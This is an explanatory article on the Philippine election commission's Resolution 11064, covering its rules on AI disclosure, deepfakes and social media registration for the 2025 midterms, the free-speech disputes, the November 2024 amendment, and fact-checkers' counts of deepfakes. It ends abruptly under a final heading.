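# COMELEC Resolution 11064: Philippine Rules on AI and Deepfakes in the 2025 Midterm Campaign

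## Why COMELEC regulated AI in campaigns, and what its 2024 resolution said

COMELEC Resolution 11064 regulates the use of social media, artificial intelligence (AI) and internet technology in Philippine election campaigns. The Commission on Elections (COMELEC), the constitutional body that runs the country's elections, adopted it on 17 September 2024 for the campaign before the 12 May 2025 midterm elections. Candidates and parties had to register their online campaign accounts and label campaign material made with AI. COMELEC also prohibited deepfakes and several other deceptive practices, but only when people used them to spread false information about candidates or the election.

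In the 2025 midterm election, Filipinos chose 12 of their 24 senators, all 317 members of the House of Representatives and their local officials, according to International IDEA's *Parliamentary Elections, 12 May 2025*. Up to a fifth of the House seats go to party-list groups, which compete on nationwide lists for seats meant for marginalised and sectoral groups. An Inquirer tally, *By the numbers*, listed 18,255 posts at stake, 68.4 million registered voters and 156 competing party-list groups.

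COMELEC has a chairman and six commissioners, and "en banc" means all seven deciding together. Under the constitution, they enforce election law and, during an election period, may supervise media that operate under government franchises or permits. Their authority over campaign advertising comes from Republic Act 9006, the *Fair Election Act* (2001). Section 3 allows election propaganda on television, on radio, in newspapers and in "any other medium", subject to COMELEC's supervision. Congress passed the act before Facebook existed, so COMELEC has had to treat the internet as "any other medium". Section 13 lets COMELEC write the detailed rules and makes breaking them an election offence.

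COMELEC extended its campaign rules to social media in stages. For the 2019 midterms, it told candidates and parties to register their official blogs and social media pages, as Patinio reported in *Comelec includes socmed use in poll campaign rules*. Resolution 10730, issued in November 2021, set the rules for the 2022 presidential election and recognised social media posts as lawful election propaganda, according to the Daily Tribune (2022). Only pages registered by candidates and parties could run campaign ads, and the ads had to name whoever paid for them, the Inquirer reported in *Comelec expands rules on pol ads run on social media* (2021). COMELEC also barred microtargeting and let advertisers target voters by little more than age, gender and place, according to the Philippine Center for Investigative Journalism.

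These rules covered declared advertising, but much of the deception in 2022 was undeclared. COMELEC admitted that it could not stop the widespread falsehoods that year because it had no jurisdiction over the platforms, as Chi (2024) recounted in *Comelec wants ban on AI, deepfake campaign materials in 2025 polls*. One commissioner told a House hearing in 2023 that the agency could not take false content down on its own. The hearing also received monitoring results from the Legal Network for Truthful Elections (LENTE), a group of election lawyers, which had found that disinformation spread mainly through "affiliate pages", accounts not directly involved with a candidate. In July 2023 COMELEC created a Task Force Kontra Fake News ("against fake news"), which it later renamed Task Force KKK sa Halalan, after the Filipino words for truth, honesty and justice.

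### From a proposed ban to a duty to disclose

COMELEC chairman George Garcia at first wanted to ban AI from the campaign, and on 28 May 2024 he asked the commission en banc to prohibit candidates from using it. He argued that AI and deepfakes defeated the purpose of a campaign, which is to inform voters truthfully, and he named President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. among the leaders whom forgers had already imitated. A month earlier, the president's communications office had warned the public about a video with manipulated audio in which Marcos appeared to tell the armed forces to act against a foreign country. Garcia then proposed both criminal charges and disqualification for candidates who used the technology, according to Patinio (2024), in *Comelec wants raps, DQ vs. poll bets who use AI, deepfake*. He also disliked AI making candidates look better than they do in life.

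The commissioners sent the proposed ban to two committees instead of adopting it, as ABS-CBN News reported in *Comelec taps committee to study proposed AI, ‘deepfake’ use*. Election watchdogs opposed the ban. LENTE thought it impossible or impractical because AI is so deeply built into ordinary digital tools, according to Malaya's *Poll watchdog rejects AI ban in 2025 polls*. Namfrel, a long-standing poll-watching organisation, warned that a ban might infringe free speech and proposed a code of conduct instead, the Inquirer reported in *Namfrel to Comelec*. Danilo Arao, a journalism professor and convenor of the watchdog Kontra Daya, said at a gathering covered by VERA Files that he saw little wisdom in banning a tool that people could use well or badly.

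COMELEC brought the parties together on 18 July 2024 at the University of the Philippines College of Law for a forum called "AI and Philippine Elections Decoded", where it also launched the renamed task force. Garcia asked the participants to help write a policy because the country had no law that defined AI or deepfakes or punished their misuse, as Patinio (2024) reported in *Task Force ‘KKK sa Halalan’ formed vs AI-driven mis/disinformation*. COMELEC conceded that existing election law limited what it could do about false information but intended to use its broad rule-making powers anyway, according to Manila Bulletin's *Comelec launches task force to fight 2025 poll disinformation* (2024).

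LENTE's director, Ona Caritos, argued at the forum for transparency rather than control of content. Her group's position paper of 3 June had drawn on its research into disinformation policies abroad, which found that regulating content led to censorship and abuse. *COMELEC urged to regulate AI and deepfakes, not content* (Galaura, 2024) also reported that Oliver Xavier Reyes, who teaches law at the university, proposed regulating the platforms instead. He thought this would be more effective and constitutionally safer, because the state would not be regulating the campaigns' own speech.

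Garcia was not yet persuaded. He asked how COMELEC could regulate everyone in a country with half a million candidates if it allowed AI. ABS-CBN News reported in *Comelec seeks to regulate AI, combat deepfakes in 2025 polls* that he said the agency lacked the staff and resources to monitor campaign material. This is a weak argument for a ban, because COMELEC would have as much trouble finding banned AI material as finding unlabelled AI material.

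By September, Garcia had changed his position. The day after COMELEC released the guidelines, he told a Senate budget hearing that it would not "absolutely prohibit" AI because AI "can be helpful if it is used properly", according to the Inquirer report *No absolute ban of AI from poll campaign*. This is the closest thing to an official explanation, since the resolution itself gives none. The objections at and before the forum probably mattered too, since Garcia had promised to base the guidelines on its outcome. But LENTE got only half of what it asked for. COMELEC adopted a disclosure rule for AI but also prohibited certain acts based on whether content is false, which is content regulation by any ordinary reading. The resolution includes Reyes's idea only in one short section on platforms.

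### Scope and definitions

Resolution 11064, COMELEC's *Guidelines on the Use of Social Media, Artificial Intelligence, and Internet Technology* (2024), took effect on 26 September 2024, according to *COMELEC Social Media Rules*, a guide by the law firm NDV Law. Article I limits the rules to digital campaigning for the May 2025 elections and the first parliamentary elections in the Bangsamoro region, which the authorities later postponed.

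A few definitions in Article II determine the scope of the rest of the resolution. A deepfake is an image, video or audio file made with AI that falsely makes an action, statement or event appear to have happened. A cheapfake is an authentic image or video placed in a new context to alter its meaning, such as a photograph of one rally passed off as another, and it doesn't require AI. A softfake is a subtle, often imperceptible edit that influences opinion without the more evident distortions of a deepfake. This last definition reflects Garcia's concern about flattering pictures, although COMELEC did not settle whether a smoothed face counts as false information.

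The cheapfake entry addressed a criticism made in May by Marlon Nombrado of the Out of the Box Media Literacy Initiative. He told Chi that such altered media were the more common problem and that COMELEC had no effective way to deal with them. Officials were soon using the term. In October 2024 the government's cybercrime centre was investigating "cheapfakes" of the Senate candidate Benhur Abalos, and Newsbytes.PH's *Gov’t probing ‘cheapfakes’ on ex-DILG chief Abalos* (2024) quoted COMELEC's definition.

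Disinformation is false or maliciously manipulated campaign information spread with intent to mislead, harm or manipulate. Misinformation is false or inaccurate campaign information, whether or not anyone intends to mislead. Because the prohibitions cover both, an honest mistake may violate them. COMELEC also classified social media as mass media, which strengthens its claim to regulate posts under the Fair Elections Act.

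### Registration

Article III originally required candidates, parties and their campaign teams to register all their official accounts, pages, websites, podcasts, blogs and vlogs. It also required registration of anything that "any person or entity" ran primarily to promote the election or defeat of a particular candidate. That clause would have covered both the affiliate pages that LENTE had described in 2023 and supporters' fan pages. In November 2024, COMELEC exempted private individuals and entities after free-speech objections, as Chi (2024) reported in *Comelec drops social media registration rule for candidates' supporters*.

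The deadline was 13 December 2024. Applicants filled in an online form and supplied a copy of a government identity card, a notarized undertaking and, if a representative was filing, a notarized authorization. In the undertaking, the candidate or party official and the social media campaign manager swore that their accounts would not misuse social media or AI for disinformation or misinformation against any party, the electoral process or COMELEC. They also swore that no foreign entity would fund or use the accounts to influence the election. Applicants then had to submit a paper copy within five days.

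COMELEC's Education and Information Department evaluated each application, Task Force KKK reviewed it and made a recommendation, and the commission en banc approved or denied it. The department then published the approved accounts, so voters could in principle check whether a page belonged to a candidate.

A candidate who failed to register faced a show-cause order, which required the candidate to explain why COMELEC should not file a complaint. The order was not a finding of guilt. COMELEC would also ask the platform to remove or block the unregistered account.

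### Disclosure

Article IV required candidates and parties to disclose any use of AI in "all election propaganda and campaign materials", however small. COMELEC's definition of AI includes any computer system that simulates human reasoning, language use or image manipulation, so the rule, read literally, covered a slogan drafted with a chatbot as well as a synthetic video. The prescribed wording suits the video much better, because the notice had to state that the content "has been manipulated using artificial intelligence" and explain in detail the nature and extent of the manipulation.

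It also had to confirm that everyone depicted in the AI-manipulated material had given prior consent. A campaign could not truthfully confirm this for an AI-generated video of a rival unless the rival had agreed, so the rule in effect kept AI likenesses of opponents out of candidates' own material, including satire labelled as AI-generated.

The notice had to form part of the material itself, not a separate file, and had to be hard to remove. Its form depended on the medium:

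- In images, the lettering could be no smaller than the largest font in the material, in a contrasting colour and inside a box or otherwise set apart. On a poster dominated by the candidate's surname, the AI notice had to be as large as the surname.
- Video needed both a written notice and a spoken one, at the beginning and at the end.
- Audio needed a spoken notice at the beginning and the end, loud enough for the average listener.

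Besides the notice, every kind of material needed some technology to verify its authenticity: visible or audible watermarks, cryptographic metadata (encrypted data inside the file about its origin and changes), or another means of tracking provenance. The technology had to show when the content was created and how it was later edited. COMELEC named no technical standard, and NDV Law advised its readers to consult technology experts.

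Platforms had a lighter duty, which began only when Task Force KKK notified them that AI had manipulated a piece of election content. They then had to adopt "reasonable mechanisms" to tell viewers about the manipulation, but COMELEC set no deadline for doing so.

If the task force found AI material without the proper notice or watermark, the candidate or party and its social media managers would receive a show-cause order, and the platform would receive a takedown request.

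### Prohibited acts

Article V applies to "any individual", a much wider class than the candidates and parties of Article IV. It lists six acts:

1. using "false amplifiers", such as fake accounts, bots and groups filled with fake users;
2. coordinated inauthentic behaviour, and the use of "hyperactive users", meaning inauthentic individuals who post or share far more than ordinary people do in order to distort debate;
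3. creating and disseminating deepfakes, cheapfakes and softfakes;
4. using fake and unregistered social media accounts;
5. creating and disseminating fake news;
6. using AI-generated content that does not comply with the disclosure rules.

Under the article's opening sentence, COMELEC treated the listed acts as misuse, and as possible election offences, only if someone committed them "for purposes of propagating disinformation and misinformation". The falsehood had to be used to endorse or campaign against a candidate or party, or to target COMELEC, the election system or the electoral process. The act also had to fall within the election and campaign period. The election period ran from 12 January to 11 June 2025. Campaigning began on 11 February for the Senate and party-list seats, and on 28 March for the House and local offices.

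The resolution did not ban synthetic media in general. A mayoral candidate could lawfully publish an AI-generated cartoon of a water buffalo singing the campaign jingle if it carried the full notice. Without the notice, the cartoon would breach Article IV, but it is hard to see how it would fall under Article V, because it would not misinform anyone. Article V would cover a clip that cloned a candidate's voice to announce, falsely, that she had withdrawn from the race, whoever made it. Labelling the clip would not make it lawful, because the deepfake item contains no exception for labelled fakes.

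COMELEC cited Section 261(z)(11) of the Omnibus Election Code of 1985 as the basis for punishment. The section covers false reports about how the vote is run, such as the printing of ballots or the transfer of a polling place, and it is doubtful that it also covers lies about candidates. An election offence under the code carries one to six years in prison, according to the news site Rappler.

### Enforcement on paper

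When Task Force KKK detected a prohibited act or received a report of one, Article V told it to take seven steps "immediately":

1. Gather, record and preserve the evidence.
2. Validate the report and make an initial investigation.
3. Issue a show-cause order to the alleged perpetrator, or to the candidate or party and its social media managers.
4. File an election-offence complaint with COMELEC's Law Department on its own initiative, without waiting for a private complainant.
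5. Send a takedown request to the platform or internet provider, or complain to a government agency such as the telecommunications regulator or the cybercrime division of the National Bureau of Investigation.
6. Refer the case to the relevant agencies if it might involve other laws, such as the data privacy and cybercrime acts, or if the platform refused to comply.
7. Publish a correction where the falsehood concerned COMELEC or the election itself.

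A takedown request had to cite the provision breached, give the exact web addresses, and carry the name and signature of an authorized official. These requirements are sensible because they let a platform see what COMELEC objects to and who is asking. But COMELEC could not remove posts itself in 2022, and it gained no power to do so in 2024. If a platform refused a request, COMELEC could only refer the refusal to another agency. Garcia told the senators that earlier requests could take months and that he hoped the guidelines would lead to same-day removals. That would depend on the platforms' cooperation, since the resolution set them no time limit.

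### The Ang Probinsyano video

The disclosure rule applied to ordinary campaign material, such as a video advertisement for Ang Probinsyano, a party-list group. A Facebook page called Pinoy Time Traveler posted it on 27 March 2025, and the television host Boy Abunda provided the voice. One clip showed a man in what appeared to be the group's shirt, and another showed a construction worker in a cap with its ballot number. FactRakers, a fact-checking project of journalism students at the University of the Philippines Diliman, ran the video through three AI detectors, and all three rated it as AI-generated with high confidence. The page's administrator confirmed this and said none of the people shown were real.

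The Facebook post carried an AI label, and the students rated the video "needs context", not false, in a check that the fact-checking site Tsek.ph (2025) dated 26 April. But they concluded that the video fell short of Article IV, and the text supports them. It required a video to include both a written and a spoken notice at the beginning and end. A platform's label is attached to the post, not the file, so it is lost when someone copies the video elsewhere. This advertisement was also on Instagram and TikTok, and the three versions had roughly 15,000 views in total.

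It is less clear whether the rule bound Pinoy Time Traveler. FactRakers held the page responsible for the failure, and section 2 of Article IV gives that view some support, because it requires "any entity" involved in distributing synthetic election media to make sure that it carries the notices. But the main duty in section 1 concerns the materials "of candidates and political parties", and the show-cause orders in section 4 go only to candidates, parties and their social media managers. Article V covers any individual who uses unlabelled AI content, but only for the purpose of spreading false information, and FactRakers reported no false claim in the video. At most, then, the page had a duty to make sure the video carried the notices, and the resolution set no evident penalty for ignoring it.

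COMELEC's rules do cover the party-list group, because the definitions of "candidate" and "party" both include such groups. Its responsibility for the 27 March video depends on whether the video was its own campaign material. The general campaign rules COMELEC issued in December, *Rules and Regulations Implementing Republic Act No. 9006* (2024), treat an online endorsement as political advertising if its main purpose is to endorse a candidate or if someone paid for it. Nobody may publish donated propaganda without written acceptance from the candidate or the party treasurer. FactRakers did not report whether Ang Probinsyano had paid for the video or accepted it. However, the group had reposted two other AI-generated videos by the same creator on its own Facebook page in March and April. Both had written disclaimers but no spoken ones, and COMELEC could have ordered the group to explain those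 posts.

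## Free-speech objections, the November 2024 amendment and the legal basis

By early October 2024, critics were calling the new rules unconstitutional. Garcia answered them at a news forum on 12 October. The Fair Elections Act refers to other media, and he said that "we decided to interpret that as to include social media", according to ABS-CBN's *Comelec defends social media regulation for 2025 elections*. He welcomed a Supreme Court challenge as the only way to find out whether COMELEC was right.

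Garcia's main practical argument was that candidates had to report what they spent on television, radio and newspaper advertising, but nobody regulated the large fees influencers earned for promoting or attacking candidates online. Aning (2024) reported in *Comelec asked* that COMELEC planned to monitor this spending with the tax bureau once it knew which accounts were campaigning. Garcia later added that registration would help combat foreign interference.

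### The objections

The Makabayan coalition, a left-wing alliance with its own Senate candidates, wrote to Garcia on 30 October. It objected to the "overbroad scope" and vagueness of Article III, which covers registration, and proposed a meeting on 4 November, according to ABS-CBN's *Makabayan bloc asks Comelec to clarify new social media guidelines*. The coalition supported the fight against disinformation but didn't want it to limit people's right to speak and campaign.

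This was a good objection, because Article III covered any page "primarily used" to promote a candidate's election or defeat, but COMELEC did not explain how it would measure that. Someone who posted about little except one candidate for a month might not know whether they had to register their personal account. Aning found it unclear whether the rule reached the millions of Filipinos who might use their existing accounts to support or oppose a candidate.

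Registration also reduced privacy, because COMELEC required the same identity papers from private registrants as from candidates. Anyone running a pseudonymous page against a mayor would have had to identify themselves to the state first. The December deadline fell a month before the election period began, and Article III had no procedure for pages opened later.

On 31 October, the watchdog Kontra Daya went further than Makabayan and called for COMELEC to repeal the whole resolution, describing it as "censorship in the guise of fighting fake news". It argued that the definitions of fake news and related terms were broad enough to include satire, parody and critical analysis. Its convenor, Danilo Arao, warned that officials could use the rules against government critics, as they had already used the Cybercrime Prevention Act. For an ordinary citizen, an election offence can bring prison, a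 lifetime ban from public office and the loss of the right to vote.

The resolution's definition of misinformation is a bigger problem for satirists than its definition of fake news because misinformation requires no intent to mislead. Fake news covers falsehoods "deliberately presented as legitimate news" with intent to deceive, mislead or manipulate, and most satirists don't expect their audience to believe them. But if some voters take a parody literally, it begins to look like false campaign information, and COMELEC wrote no exception for satire or commentary. A satirist's best defence would be that Article V, the list of prohibited acts, applies only to things done "for purposes of" spreading falsehoods.

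Garcia replied in a radio interview on 3 November, promising that COMELEC would not interfere with the content of online campaigns, because that might violate free expression (Cabalza, 2024, *Comelec justifies regulation of poll materials online*). This was a fair description of registration but not of Article V, which COMELEC cannot enforce without deciding whether a post is false. He also argued that people doing nothing wrong should not be afraid to register, which doesn't answer the privacy objection. He acknowledged that no law yet regulated social media and asked critics to give the rules a chance.

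### What Resolution 11064-A changed

Within days, Garcia met Antonio Tinio, president of the Alliance of Concerned Teachers, and promised to ask the commission en banc to drop the registration requirement for private individuals. According to Tinio, Garcia conceded that the requirement was an overreach. An Inquirer report of 7 November, *Watchdog urges Comelec to junk order setting social media use in campaigns* (2024), dated the meeting to 5 November. Manalo (2024), in *Comelec amends rule on social media accounts registration*, gave 12 November, but Garcia's promise had already been reported by then.

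The commissioners adopted Resolution 11064-A on 13 November and announced it on 18 November. They described freedom of expression as a "cornerstone of a democratic society", as quoted in Patinio's *Comelec registration not required for private online accounts*. Candidates and parties still had to register their official accounts, but the accounts of campaign teams and pages that anyone else ran for or against a candidate no longer had to be registered. COMELEC also dropped the affidavit for private individuals and the sanctions for not complying, according to GMA Integrated News' *Comelec removes mandatory socmed registration for private individuals campaigning for Eleksyon 2025*.

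The rest of the resolution remained in force. In its guide to both resolutions, NDV Law found no change to the definitions, the AI disclosure rules or the prohibited acts.

COMELEC lost its power under Article III to request takedowns over a private person's failure to register. But Article V still prohibited certain acts "by any individual" and had its own takedown procedure, with no exemption for private persons. The resolution also told Task Force KKK to look for misuse by voters and "private individuals and entities". A private citizen who posted a deceptive deepfake could therefore still face a takedown request, a show-cause order and a complaint. Chi's report that COMELEC could also no longer request takedowns of posts by private individuals who broke campaign rules is too broad.

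The amendment also created a problem in Article V, which still prohibited using "unregistered social media accounts" to spread false information. Since only candidates and parties could now register, every private account was unregistered. Read literally, the item applied to any private person who spread a campaign falsehood on social media. COMELEC presumably didn't intend this, but it should have rewritten the item.

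Arao rejected the amendment before the commissioners adopted it. He told the Inquirer that the resolution was "fundamentally flawed" and that Kontra Daya wanted self-regulation, as in the press, along with more voter education and media literacy. His position was consistent with his group's objections to the definitions and to government regulation as such, since a narrower register addressed neither. But self-regulation is a poor answer to fake accounts, because the people who run them, unlike newspapers, have no editor and no reputation to protect. Other election monitors welcomed the change, according to *Poll watchdogs laud Comelec's update on social media regulations*, and one was helping COMELEC to publicise the registration rules.

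### Paid influencers

The amendment exempted paid influencers as well as unpaid supporters, even though influencers' fees had been Garcia's main reason for wanting a register. According to PCIJ (2024), history blogger Mona Veluz-Magno told a journalism conference in May 2024 that buying advertising time was no longer the trend and that campaigns got their engagement from micro-influencers.

Luie Guia, a former elections commissioner, told the same outlet that Section 112 of the Omnibus Election Code already required influencers to report their contracts. The section obliges everyone who receives campaign money to file a sworn statement with COMELEC. Guia also argued that an influencer's fee must count towards the candidate's spending, which was limited to three pesos per registered voter for most candidates, or five for those without a party.

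Paid online endorsements also fell under the general campaign rules that COMELEC issued in December 2024. These rules classed bloggers and vloggers as media practitioners and made website owners and administrators criminally liable, along with the candidate, for showing political advertisements without the required disclosure of who paid.

The amendment made secret endorsements harder to find, though it did not legalise them. COMELEC no longer had a list of accounts to check and had to rely more on candidates and influencers to report their own deals. LENTE, a group of election lawyers, had already warned PCIJ that neither the law nor COMELEC's policies adequately covered how campaigns hired influencers.

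### Does a defamatory deepfake fit the criminal law?

The offences in Article V rest on Section 261(z)(11) of the Omnibus Election Code, which applies only to a person who acts in order to disrupt the election or confuse voters. It covers spreading "false and alarming reports or information" and circulating false orders, directives or messages. The false material must concern the printing of ballots, the postponement of the election, the transfer of a polling place or the "general conduct of the election".

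A deepfake of Garcia announcing that the election had been postponed would fit every part of this clause. A deepfake of a rival candidate taking a bribe fits badly, because it concerns the rival's character and not how COMELEC runs the vote. COMELEC could argue that the list of subjects limits only the false orders and messages, so spreading any false and alarming report to confuse voters is an offence. The grammar allows this reading, but courts generally resolve doubts about a criminal law in favour of the accused. This reading would also make many ordinary campaign lies crimes under a clause about ballots and polling places.

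A fake announcement that a candidate has withdrawn is one of the closer cases. It could confuse voters about who is running, so a court might accept that it concerns the conduct of the election.

COMELEC's definition of misinformation also omits the section's requirement of a purpose. COMELEC can't widen a criminal statute by resolution, so a person who shared a false post in good faith should not be convicted even if the post met that definition.

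Garcia himself seems to have doubted that existing law was enough. In May 2024 he asked how COMELEC could penalise troll farms and disinformation "if there's no law penalizing these types of actions". He mentioned only cyber libel as a law it could use in some cases, although Section 261(z)(11) had by then been in force for almost 40 years.

The Fair Elections Act, which requires truth in advertising and creates its own offence, is a better legal basis for acting against candidates and parties. COMELEC cited the act in the resolution's preamble but tied the prohibited acts to Section 261(z)(11). For a private person who defames a candidate with a deepfake, the obvious charge is cyber libel, but this is not a lenient alternative. It can bring up to eight years in prison, according to the EU Election Observation Mission's *Philippines 2025 Final Report* (2025), and the mission wanted the country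 to repeal criminal defamation.

### How far COMELEC may regulate people who are not candidates

The Supreme Court had ruled on COMELEC's power over private supporters' election material less than a year before COMELEC adopted Resolution 11064. During the 2022 presidential campaign, COMELEC officers removed oversized tarpaulins supporting Leni Robredo from private property. A Catholic school in Roxas City and two individual supporters sued, and the court ruled for them on 10 October 2023. Justice Marquez (2023) wrote for the majority in *St. Anthony College of Roxas City, Inc. vs. Commission on Elections* that the Fair Elections Act's rules on election propaganda apply only to material produced by candidates and parties, or on their behalf and in coordination with them. The supporters had paid for their own tarpaulins, so COMELEC had no authority to limit their size.

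COMELEC had also relied on an older size limit in the Omnibus Election Code, which did not distinguish between candidates and private citizens. The majority held that the Fair Elections Act had implicitly repealed it.

The court also applied a test from a 2015 case, *Diocese of Bacolod v. Commission on Elections*. Under this test, the state may regulate a private citizen's election speech only if the speech's main purpose is to endorse a candidate. The regulation must have a basis in law, be reasonable and narrowly tailored, and restrict speech as little as possible. It may govern only the time, place and manner of the speech, not its content.

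Two of the separate opinions matter for the online rules. Chief Justice Alexander Gesmundo agreed with the result but thought the court should have held only that COMELEC lacked statutory authority. In his view, Congress could pass a law allowing COMELEC to regulate private citizens' campaign displays, as long as the law did not restrict their content. Justice Mario Lopez dissented. He read the act as covering everyone and warned that politicians would evade the limits by claiming they had not coordinated with their supporters. The same loophole exists online, where a campaign can publish attacks through a page with no declared connection to the candidate.

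COMELEC would therefore probably have lost a court challenge to the original duty to register private pages, even without Makabayan's letter. It had based the duty on the Fair Elections Act, and the court had just held that the act's propaganda rules did not apply to independent supporters. The tarpaulin case also involved property rights, which a Facebook page doesn't raise in the same way, but the majority's reading of the act did not depend on those rights.

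But COMELEC may have conceded more than the ruling required. An influencer paid by a candidate to post is acting on the candidate's behalf and in coordination with the campaign, so the act should cover the post. COMELEC could have exempted unpaid supporters and kept requiring paid ones to register, although it would have needed a way to find out who was paid.

The AI disclosure rule is easier to defend legally because its main duty applies to candidates and parties, and it requires disclosure instead of banning speech. In a 2015 case about election surveys, which Marquez cited, the court upheld a COMELEC rule that made pollsters name their paying subscribers. That rule had a basis in the Fair Elections Act and left pollsters free to publish their surveys.

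The legal basis for Article V is more doubtful where it applies to private citizens. Section 261(z)(11) applies to "any person", so COMELEC doesn't need the Fair Elections Act to pursue someone who spreads a fake notice about polling places. COMELEC has no equally clear statute for falsehoods about candidates, and acting against them would restrict speech based on its content.

The EU Election Observation Mission had a similar concern about COMELEC's rule-making in general. Most people it consulted welcomed the new resolutions, including those on digital campaigning and AI. But the mission concluded that some resolutions had in effect created new rules and tested the limits of COMELEC's constitutional mandate. It said this "arguably amounts to de facto law-making" and left the resolutions open to challenge. It did not single out Resolution 11064 as one that went too far.

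Nobody appears to have petitioned the Supreme Court against Resolution 11064, despite Garcia's invitations to file one, perhaps because the amendment removed the part that opponents most wanted to challenge. Other COMELEC resolutions from the same election reached the court, including one on online voting from abroad. In April 2025 a government anti-communist task force challenged the campaign's anti-discrimination guidelines, and the court ordered COMELEC to comment, according to GMA Integrated News' *SC directs Comelec to comment on NTF-ELCAC petition vs anti-discrimination reso*.

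COMELEC has kept its original legal basis. In June 2026, it again cited the constitution and the Fair Elections Act when it told candidates and parties in the postponed Bangsamoro election to register their online campaign accounts (Murcia, 2026, *Comelec orders BARMM bets to register official online campaign platforms*).

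## How much AI-generated deception appeared in the 2025 campaign

Tsek.ph, a coalition of Philippine fact-checkers, identified 35 distinct altered claims during the national campaign. Eleven probably involved deepfake technology, and the other 24 were simpler edits. The count covers 11 February to 10 May 2025, two days before the vote. Gonzales and Chua (2025) published the figures in *AI fakery rises, but cheapfakes still rule the race*. This is the closest available measure of AI deception in the campaign, but it includes only what fact-checkers found and chose to check.

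Much of the altered material concerned a feud between the Marcos and Duterte families, each of which backed its own candidates for the Senate. President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. and Vice President Sara Duterte won office together in 2022 and later fell out. The House of Representatives impeached her on 5 February 2025. On 11 March the authorities arrested her father, former president Rodrigo Duterte, and sent him to the International Criminal Court over killings in his war on drugs. He still ran for mayor of Davao City and won.

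### What the deepfakes showed

One of the last deepfakes before the vote showed the president's wife, Liza Araneta-Marcos, dancing in a campaign video for the Duterte slate. On 27 April she had posted a photograph of herself on a street in Rome. The next day a YouTube channel posted a version in which she danced, with the hashtags "#ai" and "#memes". On 1 May a TikTok user combined that clip with footage of a congressman addressing the vice president, and added text urging people to vote for all ten Duterte-backed candidates and two others. Tsek.ph used a reverse image search to trace the clip to the photograph.

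The YouTube version had 59,561 views. Tsek.ph gave no figure for the TikTok version, the only one that campaigned for anyone. The "#ai" hashtag was in the YouTube caption, so copies of the clip didn't include it. Few voters are likely to have believed that the president's wife had joined the Dutertes, and the video probably worked better as mockery than as deception.

Another video promoted Apollo Quiboloy, a detained religious leader whom the Dutertes backed for the Senate. Its maker used commercial software to create a Caucasian-looking endorser who made false religious claims on Quiboloy's behalf.

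Two videos attacked left-wing candidates. One labelled dancing party-list nominees as recruiters for the New People's Army, the communist rebel force. The other showed Representative France Castro and the lawyer Renee Co carrying weapons among supposed insurgents. Such accusations, which Filipinos call red-tagging, often lead to harassment or violence, according to *2025 Philippines Midterm Elections* (2025), an assessment by the International Republican Institute, an American organisation that observes elections. These two were probably the most dangerous of the 11 for the people they depicted.

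Other clips exploited Duterte's arrest. One falsely attributed a speech in Mandarin to his daughter Sara, and another falsely attributed a statement to the basketball player LeBron James. A separate fake had Marcos quarrelling with Elon Musk over a cryptocurrency platform. The rest were mostly scams that used the faces or voices of news presenters, businessmen and Marcos to sell investments and questionable products.

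Only four of the clips that Gonzales and Chua described clearly promoted or attacked people on the ballot: the dancing video, the Quiboloy endorsement and the two rebel videos. A scam that uses a newsreader's face is a different kind of crime. The clips about Duterte's arrest are harder to classify because he was a mayoral candidate.

Ten of the 11 deepfakes had manipulated audio and nine had manipulated video, so at least eight had both. The audio matters for detection because a reverse image search can find the photograph used to make a deepfake of the first lady dancing, but it can't detect a cloned voice.

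### Simpler edits were more common

The comedian and television host Vice Ganda endorsed the Senate candidate Benhur Abalos in a real video. People then made several false versions, using edits that did not require AI, in which Vice Ganda appeared to support 12 other Senate candidates and a few people running for other offices. An edited image also showed Vico Sotto, the mayor of Pasig City, endorsing his opponent, Sarah Discaya.

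Gonzales and Chua call such edits "shallowfakes". The term is broader than the resolution's "cheapfake" because it also includes doctored images and invented social media posts. Fourteen of the 24 shallowfakes directly targeted campaigns, compared with perhaps four or five of the deepfakes. Eight shallowfakes concerned the vice president's impeachment, four imitated or distorted the work of news organisations, and some fell into more than one of these groups. Their makers mostly put a misleading voice-over on real footage, cut clips selectively or altered screenshots.

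These proportions may understate the role of AI. A wholly synthetic clip is harder to expose than an edited endorsement because there is no original to compare it with, and a convincing one may never reach a fact-checker. The proportions may also overstate AI's role, since deepfakes attracted a lot of attention in 2025 and fact-checkers may have pursued them more eagerly than ordinary edits.

The count of 35, which includes the 11 deepfakes, also covers only altered media rather than all false claims. It would presumably exclude an unaltered photograph of a foreign protest passed off as a rally for Duterte. So too would it exclude AI material with no evident falsehood, such as the Ang Probinsyano advertisement.

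### The EU mission's monitoring

From 28 March to 11 May, the European Union Election Observation Mission assessed the content and tone of 99,642 social media posts, of which 51,829 were about the election. The mission concluded that disinformation "had a limited impact on shaping the election campaign", although the people it consulted had expected disinformation to be a dominant topic. It gave COMELEC and the platforms part of the credit for the limited impact.

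As evidence, the mission noted that VERA Files and Rappler, which it called the main fact-checking initiatives, had reviewed only 57 election-related posts during the campaign, 46 on national matters and 11 on local ones. This is weak evidence, because how many posts two newsrooms review depends on their staff and priorities as well as on how much falsehood is circulating. The mission did not say how many of the 57 posts involved AI. They also cannot be added to the 35 distinct claims counted by Tsek.ph, because the units differ and the two counts may overlap.

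The mission's own monitoring is more informative, but an annex to its report shows how the choice of accounts limited what it could find. The mission followed 2,305 accounts:

| Type of account | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 1,496 |
| Parties | 469 |
| Influencers | 168 |
| State institutions | 105 |
| Online media outlets | 50 |
| Civil society organisations | 17 |

Candidates and parties therefore made up 85% of the sample. The mission chose accounts with at least 3,000 followers, based on their reach, content, language and leaning towards a political dynasty. It concentrated on Facebook but also did some analysis of TikTok, where the dancing video had appeared as campaign material.

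Candidates had little reason to post deepfakes of their rivals on pages that voters knew were theirs. The mission rated 50.8% of candidates' posts as positive and 48.5% as neutral, leaving less than 1% for everything else. Deceptive material was more likely to come from anonymous pages and small accounts, many of which the follower threshold would have excluded.

The monitoring also began 17 days after Duterte's arrest, so it missed the first wave of falsehoods about the arrest. Monitors classified posts by topic and tone, and the annex gives no separate figure for AI-generated content. The annex lists Google Lens and TinEye for verifying content, but these tools search by image and do not detect synthetic speech.

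The mission's finding is still good evidence that AI fakes did not dominate the public campaign. Its monitors worked in the main Philippine languages and followed the country's large media outlets as well as its politicians. If a deepfake had upended a Senate race, candidates and journalists would have talked about it constantly, and the mission would almost certainly have noticed. The finding is much weaker evidence of how many fakes circulated with less public attention.

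The mission found one kind of deception among the candidates themselves. Four local candidates each gained more than a million Facebook followers in 44 days, without any campaign activity that could explain it, and their posts then reached more people. Only two of the four won, according to the Inquirer's *Poll observers from EU note socmed misuse, ‘outdated’ laws* (2025).

### The case that disinformation mattered more

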